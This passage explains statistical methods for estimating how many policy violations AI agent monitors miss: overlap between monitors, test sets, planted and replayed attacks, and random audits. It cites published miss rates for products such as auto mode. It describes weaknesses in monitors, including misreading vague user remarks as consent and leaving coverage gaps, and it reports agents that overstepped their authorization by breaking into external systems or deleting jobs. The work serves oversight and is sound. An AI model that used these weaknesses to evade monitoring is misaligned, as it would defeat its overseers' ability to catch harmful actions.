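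The unknowns can all be estimated only if there are at least as many independent counts as unknowns. Two monitors sort actions into four groups. Once the total is known, only three of the four counts are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two rates for each monitor. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes the same comparison for three tests, which give seven independent counts for seven unknowns.

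| Monitors | Groups of agents | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Two monitors are enough if the company can divide its agents into two groups, such as two departments, and violations are more common in one group than in the other. Hui and Walter's general rule is that *R* tests require at least *R* / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) groups, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

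The table includes a count of the actions that no monitor flagged. Without that count, three monitors give only seven counts to determine eight unknowns, one of which is the total number of actions. The invented company can calculate the missing count by subtracting the number of flagged actions from the total on its billing counter, so it doesn't need a record of what the allowed actions contained.

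Even when there are as many counts as unknowns, the basic model still assumes that monitors err independently within each of the two groups of actions. If there are several groups of agents, it also assumes that each monitor has the same catch rate and false alarm rate in all of them. This second assumption may fail for two departments whose agents do different work, since a monitor may be better at recognising dangerous shell commands than leaks of customer data.

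An analyst can add terms for dependence between monitors, but each pair may need two terms, one for violations and one for harmless actions. Four monitors have six spare counts, so at two terms per pair they can cover only three of their six pairs.

The model also has no information about which actions break the company's policy. It splits the actions into the two groups that best explain why the monitors agree. If the monitors all tend to flag force-pushes, including those that users have authorised, the model may count the authorised ones as violations and overestimate the monitors' accuracy. Kohli tried a well-known latent class method, Dawid-Skene, and another method that gives more weight to more accurate models. They closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the nine models' actual accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

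The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that about 50,000 samples, split between two populations, would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 70 percent to within about 5 percentage points. Company logs can be much larger, but precision depends on the number of violations, which may be a very small share of the actions.

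Latent classes can also describe different kinds of violation, such as the plain and disguised ones in the earlier example. The data then include only confirmed violations that at least one monitor caught, so the number that every monitor missed is again unknown. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that the catches determine this number in such a model only if there are at least twice as many monitors as kinds of violation, so two kinds would require at least four monitors.

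### Counting actions that no log recorded

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports five studies that tested capture-recapture on AI agents. Several logs each lost some records of what an agent did, and the studies estimated how many actions, harmful or not, were missing from all of them. The studies did not estimate missed violations, but they are still relevant because the calculation is the same and the true count was known.

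In the first four studies, an agent worked through queues of office or infrastructure tickets. Three complete logs recorded its actions: the agent program's own trace, the log of a gateway that relayed its requests, and a comparison of the system's state before and after the work. Theodoro then deleted records at random, estimated the true number of actions using a log-linear model with no three-way interaction, and repeated this many times. A 95 percent interval should contain the true count about 95 percent of the time, and Theodoro set 90 percent as the pass mark.

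The method passed when the logs lost records one at a time and exact identifiers linked the remaining records. It failed under other conditions.

| Condition | Intervals with the true count | Same test without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Records matched by what the action did, office tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Records matched by what the action did, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose individual actions no log listed | 75.9% | 94.6% |
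| A log lost all the records of one script together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Loss a fifth higher for actions the state comparison could not show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time | 55.9% | 95.2% |

The 18.7 percent result is the most worrying for a company that compares monitors. The logs lost slightly more of the actions that the third record could not show, much as two monitors might miss the violations that a third also tends to miss. The intervals were hardly wider than before, so an analyst looking only at the output would have seen no sign of the problem. Theodoro added this test and the one with 12 consecutive actions after the planned analyses.

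The fifth study used real losses. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate service counted every action. Each program sent out a trace of its activity, and the servers that received its requests kept an access log. Theodoro simultaneously shut down the two relays that carried these records and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The third record was the final state of the system, which does not show actions that later actions overwrote or undid. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8 percent appeared in none of the three records.

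Because one outage affected both the traces and the access logs, the main estimate combined them into a single list and compared it with the final state, using the Lincoln-Petersen formula. It also used a wider interval to allow for losses that came in clusters. Of 300 planned runs, Theodoro excluded 23 for technical faults, such as requests that went out late. The interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97 percent.

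If the excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 90 percent, with a confidence interval from 86 to 93 percent, which does not establish that the method meets the 90 percent mark. The exclusions probably had little to do with the method, since most happened around times when the laptop running the tests was asleep or low on battery. When Theodoro scored the 20 excluded runs that had left full records, the method's interval contained the true count in 19.

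Without the final state, the method almost always failed. Estimates from the traces and access logs alone contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs and were too low by 54 actions on average. Both logs were missing the same stretches of activity, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had missed.

Theodoro also calculated the odds ratio that would have made each run's estimate correct. The median was 1.04, and half the runs fell between 0.83 and 1.29. The final state and the combined logs were therefore close to independent in most runs, whereas auto mode and the testers had an odds ratio of 3.14. An interval that allowed odds ratios from 1 to 1.5 contained the true count in 271 runs, but Theodoro chose that range after seeing the results.

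The evidence comes from one author, and the evidence on real losses comes from one test system. The runs reused the same recorded sessions, so 277 runs provide less information than 277 separate deployments would.

### Six conditions for a reliable count

From the five studies, Theodoro derives six conditions for estimating the number of unlogged actions:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, the company can read the total from it and needs no estimate.
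2. Exact identifiers link the records of one action in different logs.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a batch of actions as a unit.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the final state was.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

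An analyst cannot tell from the estimate whether these conditions hold. Checking them requires examining how the system produces its logs.

Lists of violations also need exact identifiers. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, point out that false matches make the lists seem more complete than they are, and that missed matches have the opposite effect. If an agent runs the same deletion command twice, and A catches one run and B the other, a company that matches by command text would count a shared catch that never happened and underestimate A's miss rate.

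The conditions about a different kind of record are harder to meet for missed violations. Two language models that read the same transcript are like the traces and access logs, which failed together. A record of damage, such as restored backups or stolen credentials that someone later used, does not depend on a model's judgement of a command. But it may still fail the fifth condition, because monitors may most easily recognise violations that cause obvious damage. Auditing randomly chosen actions avoids that problem.

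## Testing a monitor on violations already known

Most of the miss rates that companies publish for their monitors come from tests. A company collects actions it already knows are violations, runs the monitor on them and counts how many the monitor allows. The test doesn't require a record of what the monitor allowed in ordinary use, and the company can repeat it whenever the monitor changes.

The test result applies to ordinary use only if the monitor misses the same share of known violations as of unknown ones. Estimates from the overlap of two monitors depend on the same assumption, with the violations that monitor B catches serving as the known ones. A larger test set makes the result more precise but does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

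The known violations must also come from a source other than the monitor. If the invented company tested its monitor on the 400 violations the monitor had already blocked, it would probably block nearly all of them again. That would show only that an update had not broken anything. Pal and colleagues give a similar warning about running a trial policy alongside the one in force. Disagreements between the two are worth investigating, but agreement does not show that a decision was right.

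### Violations that people noticed

The best-known miss rate for auto mode comes from 52 real actions by Anthropic's agents. Anthropic calls the actions overeager, meaning that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user would have approved. An employee had denied each action at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode missed 17 percent of them, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". The fast filter alone missed 6.6 percent.

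Nine misses in 52 actions would give a rate of 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 30 percent. No whole number of misses in 52 gives 6.6 percent, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which makes the interval approximate. Averaging runs reduces the effect of the monitor's inconsistency but adds no new cases. Estimating a rate of 17 percent to within 5 points would take about 220 actions. Anthropic had only 52 because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

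The way these actions were selected may make the measured miss rate too low. Employees deny the actions they recognise as dangerous, and a monitor may recognise the same ones. In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 4.2 percent of the commands that testers blocked but 11.0 percent of all the commands. Anthropic also tuned the monitor's fast filter on the 52 actions and compared versions of the classifier's input partly by how well each did on them. Monitors often do worse on new cases than on the ones used to design them.

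The rate could also be too high if the people who compiled the set chose instructive cases over routine ones. The 52 actions cannot show which effect is larger.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague remark by the user, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a force-push or a similar step. A test set without actions that users had only partly authorised would not have revealed this weakness.

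In the abstract of their stress test, Ji and colleagues describe the 17 percent as a rate "on production traffic", which is broader than what Anthropic measured. Anthropic measured its false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but the miss rate comes only from the 52 selected actions.

### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the transcripts of its internal coding agents after they have acted. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months and had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others that might have escaped notice. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

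The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many cases employees reported. If they reported 10 and the monitor flagged them all, its miss rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they reported 100 and it flagged them all, the upper limit would be 3 percent.

The other problem is that employees may notice only the obvious cases, which more reports would not solve. The comparison then reveals little, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In the invented deployment, suppose that 50 of 500 violations are obvious and employees report only those. If the monitor catches all 50 but only 350 of the other 450, it has a perfect record on the reported cases but misses 20 percent of all violations.

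The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, either because no agent did anything that serious or because the monitor failed to recognise it.

### Harm that surfaces later

A monitor that blocks actions raises a further difficulty. If an employee discovers a deleted database or a leaked password, the monitor must have allowed the action that caused it. Reports of harm therefore contain only misses, and the company has to combine them with its blocks:

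apparent miss rate = misses found later / (violations blocked + misses found later)

Cancer screening programmes use the same calculation. They count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next appointment. If screening finds 80 cancers and doctors diagnose another 20 before the next round, the apparent catch rate is 80 percent.

Two errors affect that figure. A slow-growing cancer that the scan missed may cause no symptoms before the next appointment, so nobody counts it as a miss. A fast-growing cancer may begin after a scan that was correctly clear, and the programme may count it as a miss anyway.

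The first error is likely to be serious for agents, because some violations do harm that nobody notices. Of the violations the monitor missed in this invented month, someone notices nine in ten deletions but only one in ten leaks.

| | Blocked | Missed | Misses noticed | True miss rate | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 340 | 60 | 54 | 15% | 14% |
| Leaks | 60 | 40 | 4 | 40% | 6% |
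| All | 400 | 100 | 58 | 20% | 13% |

The monitor is much worse at stopping leaks than deletions, but its apparent rates make it look better at stopping leaks. An operator who relied on those rates would try to improve how it handles deletions instead of leaks.

The second error also has a counterpart, in which staff blame a monitored agent for damage that a colleague or an unmonitored program caused. If they avoid that mistake, the apparent miss rate is a valid minimum, because every miss they found is real.

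Harm can also take months to come to light. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cybersecurity exercises in which its models had broken into real third-party systems after a configuration error left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Any count of January's incidents made before August would have missed the fourth.

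### Replaying recorded incidents

Once a company has found an incident, it can run a monitor on the transcript to see what the monitor would have done. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through auto mode, which had not been running at the time. Auto mode would have blocked 66 percent of the agent's actions in one incident, 55 percent in another and 7 percent in the third. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have caught two of the three.

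Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give miss rates, because they are shares of all actions, including harmless ones. A miss rate per incident can also differ from a miss rate per action. Auto mode would have missed one incident in three, but each incident contained many actions, and a monitor that allows some harmful actions may still stop the attack.

Anthropic also replayed the incidents through a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. This monitor would probably have missed the incident in which auto mode blocked the most, since it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. It would have flagged the other two, including the one that auto mode mostly allowed. A company with only one of these incidents on record could have judged either monitor reliable or useless, depending on which one it had.

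The 7 percent block rate in the incident may also be weak evidence about ordinary use, because auto mode has instructions not to block intended security exercises, and Anthropic suggests that the session looked like one.

A recorded transcript does not show how the agent would have responded to a block, so Anthropic ran a limited number of trials in which it restarted all three models from points where auto mode would have stopped them. One model often tried similar actions again, and auto mode often blocked those too. The other two usually did not continue their attacks.

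### Planting violations

A company with too few real violations to test its monitor can create some. Mills proposed doing this in software by planting defects. If testers find 40 of 50 planted defects, they have probably found about 80 percent of the real ones too. If they have found 120 real defects, the program had about 150, and about 30 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones. For example, if the testers found only half of the real defects, the program had 240, and 120 remain.

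Airports test their security staff in a similar way, using a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. This lets the airport measure how often staff catch threats that almost never occur, while they do their normal work. But the catch rate covers only the threats in the picture library, and screeners may learn to recognise the pictures. Frequent fictional threats may also keep screeners more alert than rare real ones would.

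For an agent monitor, the result also depends on where the company plants the violation. Sending a forbidden command straight to the classifier tests only the classifier. If an agent instead carries out the forbidden step in an isolated copy of the company's systems, the test also covers the permission rules and exemptions, so it can reveal violations that never reach the monitor.

Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to places where it should not go. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of them, and the fast filter alone missed 1.8 percent. With 1,000 cases, the 95 percent interval for auto mode's miss rate is 4.4 to 7.3 percent, far narrower than the interval for the 52 real actions. But it covers only one kind of violation, and the cases were synthetic.

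### Failures injected into real coding sessions

Planted cases look more realistic if the rest of the session is real. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserts failures into records of real coding sessions. The company's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes a library of more than 40 kinds of failure, some from real incidents and others from theoretical concerns.

Apollo Research tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, and the work also included existing benchmarks and tests in which a model played the attacker (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). The pilot raised the question of whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent writes it or when the agent runs or publishes it. If a test counts a miss whenever the agent writes a risky change without being blocked, a monitor that acts only when the agent runs or publishes the change will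 appear to miss violations that it would have stopped before they did harm.

After the first round, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it, including on a set that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

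The held-out set matters because Anthropic could have improved its score on the shared attacks by fitting the monitor to them. For a rough check, we can start from a miss rate of 12 percent. Catching half of the misses leaves 6 percent, and losing 2 percent of the earlier catches adds about 1.8 points, which gives 7.8 percent. That is close to the 7 percent for both sets together, so most of the improvement seems to apply to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so the figures have no confidence intervals.

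Anthropic warns that the 7 percent "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and adds that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7 percent is not a safe upper limit for ordinary use either, because malicious violations are not always harder to catch. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent of actions by agents that were only trying to help, and many of those misses depended on what the user had authorised.

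The labels on planted cases can be wrong too. When no simple program can check for a failure, Apollo uses other monitors to label the cases, which it acknowledges is circular. It reduces the problem by telling the labelling monitor how the failure got there and by using much more computing time on each case than a working monitor could. Even so, a few wrong labels would distort the measured miss rate. If 3 of every 100 planted cases were actually harmless and the monitor correctly allowed them, a measured miss rate of 7 percent would correspond to a true rate of 4 in 97, or about 4 percent.

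### One monitor, several test sets

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the test set. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described tests of a monitor that reads transcripts from the company's internal agents. The monitor missed none of a set of synthetic transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour. It missed 2 of 7 real transcripts (29 percent) that Anthropic had selected for reckless behaviour or security risks. It missed nearly all of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

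The previous version of the monitor had flagged 92 percent of the synthetic transcripts and 6 of the 7 real ones. The update therefore seemed to do better on the synthetic transcripts and slightly worse on the real ones. But a difference of one transcript could easily be due to chance, and 2 misses in 7 are compatible with any miss rate from about 4 to 71 percent. With so few real cases, Anthropic could not tell whether the improvement on synthetic transcripts carried over to real ones.

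Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate on the same tasks ranged from 0.2 to 23 percent, depending on the planted cases (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*). They argue that nobody should apply such a rate to deployment without an explicit reason to think the cases are informative.

Whoever builds a test set often simply decides how many difficult cases to include. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a guardrail on 29 drafts, of which 10 were clear violations, 8 were clean and the rest were meant to get past the guardrail's published list of patterns. The guardrail caught 68.8 percent of the violations. According to the paper, this figure shows how the guardrail fails, not how often it would fail on real traffic. More clear violations in the set would probably have raised the catch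 rate without any change to the guardrail.

### Published miss rates for auto mode

Miss rates in tests of auto mode have ranged from 5.7 to 81 percent. The intervals in this table account only for chance variation, with each violation counted as a separate case.

| Test set | Violations | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
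| Apollo's attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | not given | 7% | – |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11.0% | 9.3–13.0% |
| Apollo's attacks, before improvements (Anthropic) | not given | 12% | – |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Ambiguous requests, newer version (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Ambiguous requests, violations that reached the classifier (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% | 60–79% |
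| Ambiguous requests, all violations (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% | 74–87% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. One likely reason is that some cases depend more than others on what the user permitted. Leaking a password or running a clearly dangerous command is usually wrong whatever the user asked for. In the sets built around obvious danger or deliberate attacks, auto mode missed at most about one in eight violations. Cancelling a job, however, is wrong only if the job belongs to someone else. Auto mode missed far more violations when the request left it unclear what the agent was allowed to change, which fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier misclassifies vague remarks as consent.

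Coverage accounts for another part of the range. Only the 81.0 percent figure is known to include violations that bypassed the classifier. To get an overall miss rate from a test of the classifier alone, a company has to combine the classifier's miss rate with coverage. At 64 percent coverage, even the 5.7 percent miss rate on leaks would become 40 percent overall.

The tests also used different versions of the product. Anthropic strengthened auto mode between Apollo's two rounds of tests, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested a newer version than Ji and colleagues. Even with a single version, averaging the rows would not give a rate for ordinary use, because the number of cases in each row reflects what the researchers chose to test.

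Anthropic reports that the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Claude models running auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This result is not a miss rate, because an injection also fails if the agent ignores the hidden instructions, which leaves the monitor with nothing to block. With permission checks and other added safeguards switched off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded, so the monitor may have had very few violations to judge.

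### Reweighting results by type of violation

If a test set contains the right types of violation in the wrong proportions, the company can correct for that. It measures the miss rate for each type and weights it by that type's share of real violations:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of violations × miss rate) over all types

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which missed 15 percent of one curated set of violations and 46 percent of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. If 10 percent of a company's violations were injections and the rest resembled the curated set, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 46, or about 18 percent. If 90 percent were injections, it would be about 43 percent.

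The company does not know each type's share of all violations, because that depends on the violations its monitor missed. It could use the shares among its blocks instead, but blocks underrepresent the types that the monitor catches less often. Suppose that 300 of its 400 confirmed blocks are of the first type and 100 are injections. Weighting by blocks gives an overall miss rate of 23 percent.

A better method divides the number of blocks of each type by the monitor's catch rate for that type. The 300 blocks represent 300 / 0.85 = 353 violations, and the 100 blocks represent 100 / 0.54 = 185. The monitor therefore missed 138 of 538 violations, or 26 percent. A block-only log is enough for this calculation if the test's miss rate for each type also holds in ordinary use.

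The method fails for the types of violation that the monitor misses most. If the agents also committed 300 violations through file edits that never reached the monitor, the log would contain no blocks of that type, and the calculation would give no sign of those violations. The true miss rate would be 438 / 838, or 52 percent.

Violations of a type that the monitor catches only occasionally are almost as hard to count. If the log has 10 blocks of one type and the monitor caught 1 of 20 test cases, the best estimate is 10 / 0.05 = 200 violations. But 1 catch in 20 is consistent with a catch rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so the actual number could be anywhere from 40 to nearly 8,000.

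Violations of the same type can also differ in how hard they are to detect. If real leaks are less obvious than planted ones, the test will tend to underestimate how often the monitor misses leaks, and correcting the share of leaks won't fix that. Dividing leaks into narrower types would help, but each type would then have fewer test cases, and someone would have to sort the real blocks into the same types.

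### What GovAI asks companies to report

For monitors that read transcripts afterwards, a flag is only the first step towards a response. Later filters may discard it, and a human reviewer may dismiss it. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. It makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report what share of their models' output the monitors read, for each type of deployment.
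2. Report what share of planted attacks the monitoring system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the planted attacks resemble the real attacks that they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks the company catches. If monitors read 90 percent of the output, 80 percent of attacks in that output reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90 percent of those, the company catches 65 percent of attacks. This assumes attacks are as common in the output the monitors read as in the rest.

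That assumption may fail, because coverage can vary greatly within one company. In its April report, Anthropic said that one of its monitors checked 25 percent of the exchanges containing actions from its most common agent programs, but only 0.2 percent of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. A single average would hide this difference. The monitor also checked everything that a second monitor had flagged. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company check for such gaps, including whether agents can cause their own traffic to skip monitoring.

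The second recommendation matters because people see so few of the flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. In its one test of the steps between flagging and review, a small one, Anthropic placed 5 transcripts from an internal exercise among a day's ordinary traffic. The monitoring system's second stage, which discards 95 percent of the first stage's flags, brought 4 of the 5 to researchers' attention. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

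The same weakness appeared in real incidents. The monitor flagged two cases in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on, so neither reached a researcher through the monitoring system. Anthropic thinks this happened because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A count of flags would have recorded both incidents as catches.

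GovAI's third and fourth figures are less important for a monitor that blocks actions, because a block takes effect without a reviewer. The first and fifth apply whether or not the monitor blocks actions. The fifth, how closely planted attacks resemble real ones, is the hardest to provide, because a company needs real violations to compare them with. Anthropic's published test set for auto mode had 52 real violations.

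## Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions

A company can measure its monitor's misses directly by having people review a random sample of the allowed actions. If 1 in 10,000 of the sampled actions is a violation, then about 1 in 10,000 of all allowed actions is too, subject to sampling error. The company doesn't need a second monitor or a test set that resembles real violations. It also doesn't need to assume which violations are hard for the monitor to detect, because every allowed action is equally likely to be sampled.

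Reviewers have to look for misses among the allowed actions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for searches that select documents for people to read, such as a lawyer's search for evidence. Labeling the selected documents, even all of them, cannot put a useful limit on the number of relevant documents the search left out. A monitor's blocks correspond to the selected documents, and its misses correspond to the relevant documents left out.

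The company also has to draw the sample from a record of everything its agents did, because a sample of the monitor's decisions would leave out violations that never reached the monitor.

### Weighting each reviewed action

The draw does not have to give every action the same chance, as long as the company knows each chance and none is zero. This known chance is the action's inclusion probability. The number of misses is then

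estimated misses = sum of (1 / inclusion probability) over the violations found among reviewed allowed actions

Suppose a company reviews one in 100 allowed shell commands and one in 1,000 allowed file reads. If reviewers find two violations among the commands and one among the reads, the estimate is 2 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,200 misses.

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is correct on average because a miss with a 1 in 100 chance of review adds 100 to the total when it is reviewed and nothing otherwise, which averages to one. This is true of each miss separately, so it doesn't matter whether the monitor's misses are alike or whether another monitor would have missed them too.

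When the chance of review depends only on whether the monitor blocked the action, the weighting reduces to a formula that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 for medical tests. Let *B* be the number of blocked actions and *b* the share of reviewed blocks that are violations. Let *A* and *a* be the same quantities for allowed actions. Then

catch rate = (*B* × *b*) / (*B* × *b* + *A* × *a*)

The earlier cancer screening example used this correction to estimate the scan's catch rate at 57 percent. If the biopsies had found 6 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 patients with normal scans, the estimate would have been 53 percent. Similarly, most of the uncertainty in a monitor's estimated catch rate comes from the few violations that reviewers find among allowed actions.

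### How many reviews a low miss rate takes

In the hypothetical deployment, reviewers have read all 5,000 blocks and confirmed 400 violations. They then read a random sample of 3,000 of the 995,000 allowed actions and find no violations.

The estimated number of misses is zero, but the true number could be much higher. If *n* random reviews find no violations, violations could still make up as much as about 3 / *n* of the allowed actions, at 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 reviews, that is 0.1 percent, or 995 misses. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 995 / 1,395, or 71 percent.

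| Reviews, all clean | Most misses still possible | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 995 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 43% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 7% |

Even with a limit of 0.1 percent, the monitor could miss more violations than it catches, because the violations it catches make up only 0.04 percent of all actions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning. If 1 percent of documents are relevant and an audit shows that at most 0.5 percent are both relevant and missed, the search may still have missed half of the relevant ones.

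A more sophisticated procedure would not reduce the number of reviews much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that can rule out *m* misses when there are none needs a number of reviews proportional to the number of allowed actions divided by *m*. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each action to review and also labels every block. For 995,000 allowed actions and 100 misses, the ratio is 9,950, and a simple random sample needs about three times that many reviews.

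The table also assumes that the reviewers find no violations. If the monitor had missed 100 violations, reviewers would find about three of them in 30,000 reviews. Finding three would give the right estimate of 100 misses, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 21 to 291 misses, or a miss rate between 5 and 42 percent.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) face the same statistical problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* when they test how often a model writes insecure code. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. They therefore alter the model so that it fails more often, then extrapolate back to the original. This method can't be applied to actions that agents have already taken.

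Ordinary intervals do not account for reviewers who keep sampling until the interval looks good and then stop. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of agents' success rates, each with 3,000 tasks, and recalculated a 95 percent interval after every task. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5 percent of the audits. With a confidence sequence, a method designed for repeated checks, this rose to 99.5 percent, but the intervals were wider. A company can avoid the wider intervals by fixing the number of reviews in advance.

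### Sampling by risk score

Since so few allowed actions are violations, a company may prefer to review the ones that look dangerous. For example, a model could give each allowed action a risk score, and reviewers could use 2,000 of their 3,000 reviews on the 1 percent with the highest scores.

| | Top 1% by score | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | 9,950 | 985,050 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
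| Misses that each find represents | 5 | 985 |
| Violations found | 40 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 199 | 0 |
| Upper limit | about 270 | about 2,955 |

The estimate is 199 misses, a miss rate of 33 percent. The random sample of 3,000 allowed actions contained no misses, which is consistent with this estimate because a sample of that size would contain none of the 199 more than half the time.

The monitor evidently misses at least a quarter of violations, but the reviewers now know less about how high the miss rate could be. Because they reviewed only 1,000 actions in the low-score group, that group could contain up to about 2,955 misses, compared with the previous limit of 995 for all allowed actions. Adding the 199 misses puts the highest plausible miss rate at about 89 percent, up from 71 percent. A single violation among the 1,000 low-score reviews would have raised the estimated miss rate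 from 33 to 75 percent.

Standard formulas can hide this problem. They calculate uncertainty from the variation among the labels, so 1,000 identical labels add no uncertainty. An interval based only on the 40 violations would run from about 27 to 40 percent and look precise.

Reviewing high-scoring actions is a good way to find misses, but some low-scoring actions must also be reviewed to put an upper bound on how many remain. Ameur and colleagues divide the reviews using a standard rule that minimises the variance of the estimate. An action's chance of review should be proportional to √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that it is a violation, but never below a fixed minimum.

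In the high-score group, *q* is about 2 percent. If *q* were 1 in 10,000 in the low-score group, the rule would assign only about 370 of the 3,000 reviews to the high-score group, because the low-score group is 99 times as large. The company's two-to-one split would be best only if the low-score group contained practically no misses, and the company does not know before the audit whether that is true.

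A score based on past errors can also become outdated. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated audits of 4,000 records in which the errors had moved without any change in the visible data. With about 100 reviews, sampling where errors had occurred before gave a typical estimation error 15 percent larger than uniform sampling did. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.9 percent for uniform sampling. The researchers built this case to be difficult, but agents and monitors do change with every new version.

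### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run audits of this kind every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. Content that moderators remove before anyone sees it has no views, so this figure resembles the share of allowed actions that are violations. Calculating a miss rate would require combining it with the removals.

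Each day the system draws a sample of the content that people viewed, giving each item the weight

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵞ + ε)

The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest usually sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item's probability on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate is

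prevalence = sum of (views / *p*) over violating items / sum of (views / *p*) over all sampled items

When both exponents are 1, dividing by *p* cancels the views, so each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. An item with a score of 0.5 counts about one-fiftieth as much as one with a score of 0.01. The scores thus affect how labelling effort is distributed, but not what counts as a violation.

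Unequal weights have a cost, which Pinterest tracks through the effective sample size. If *a* is the weight that a sampled item carries in the estimate, then

effective sample size = (sum of *a*)² / (sum of *a*²)

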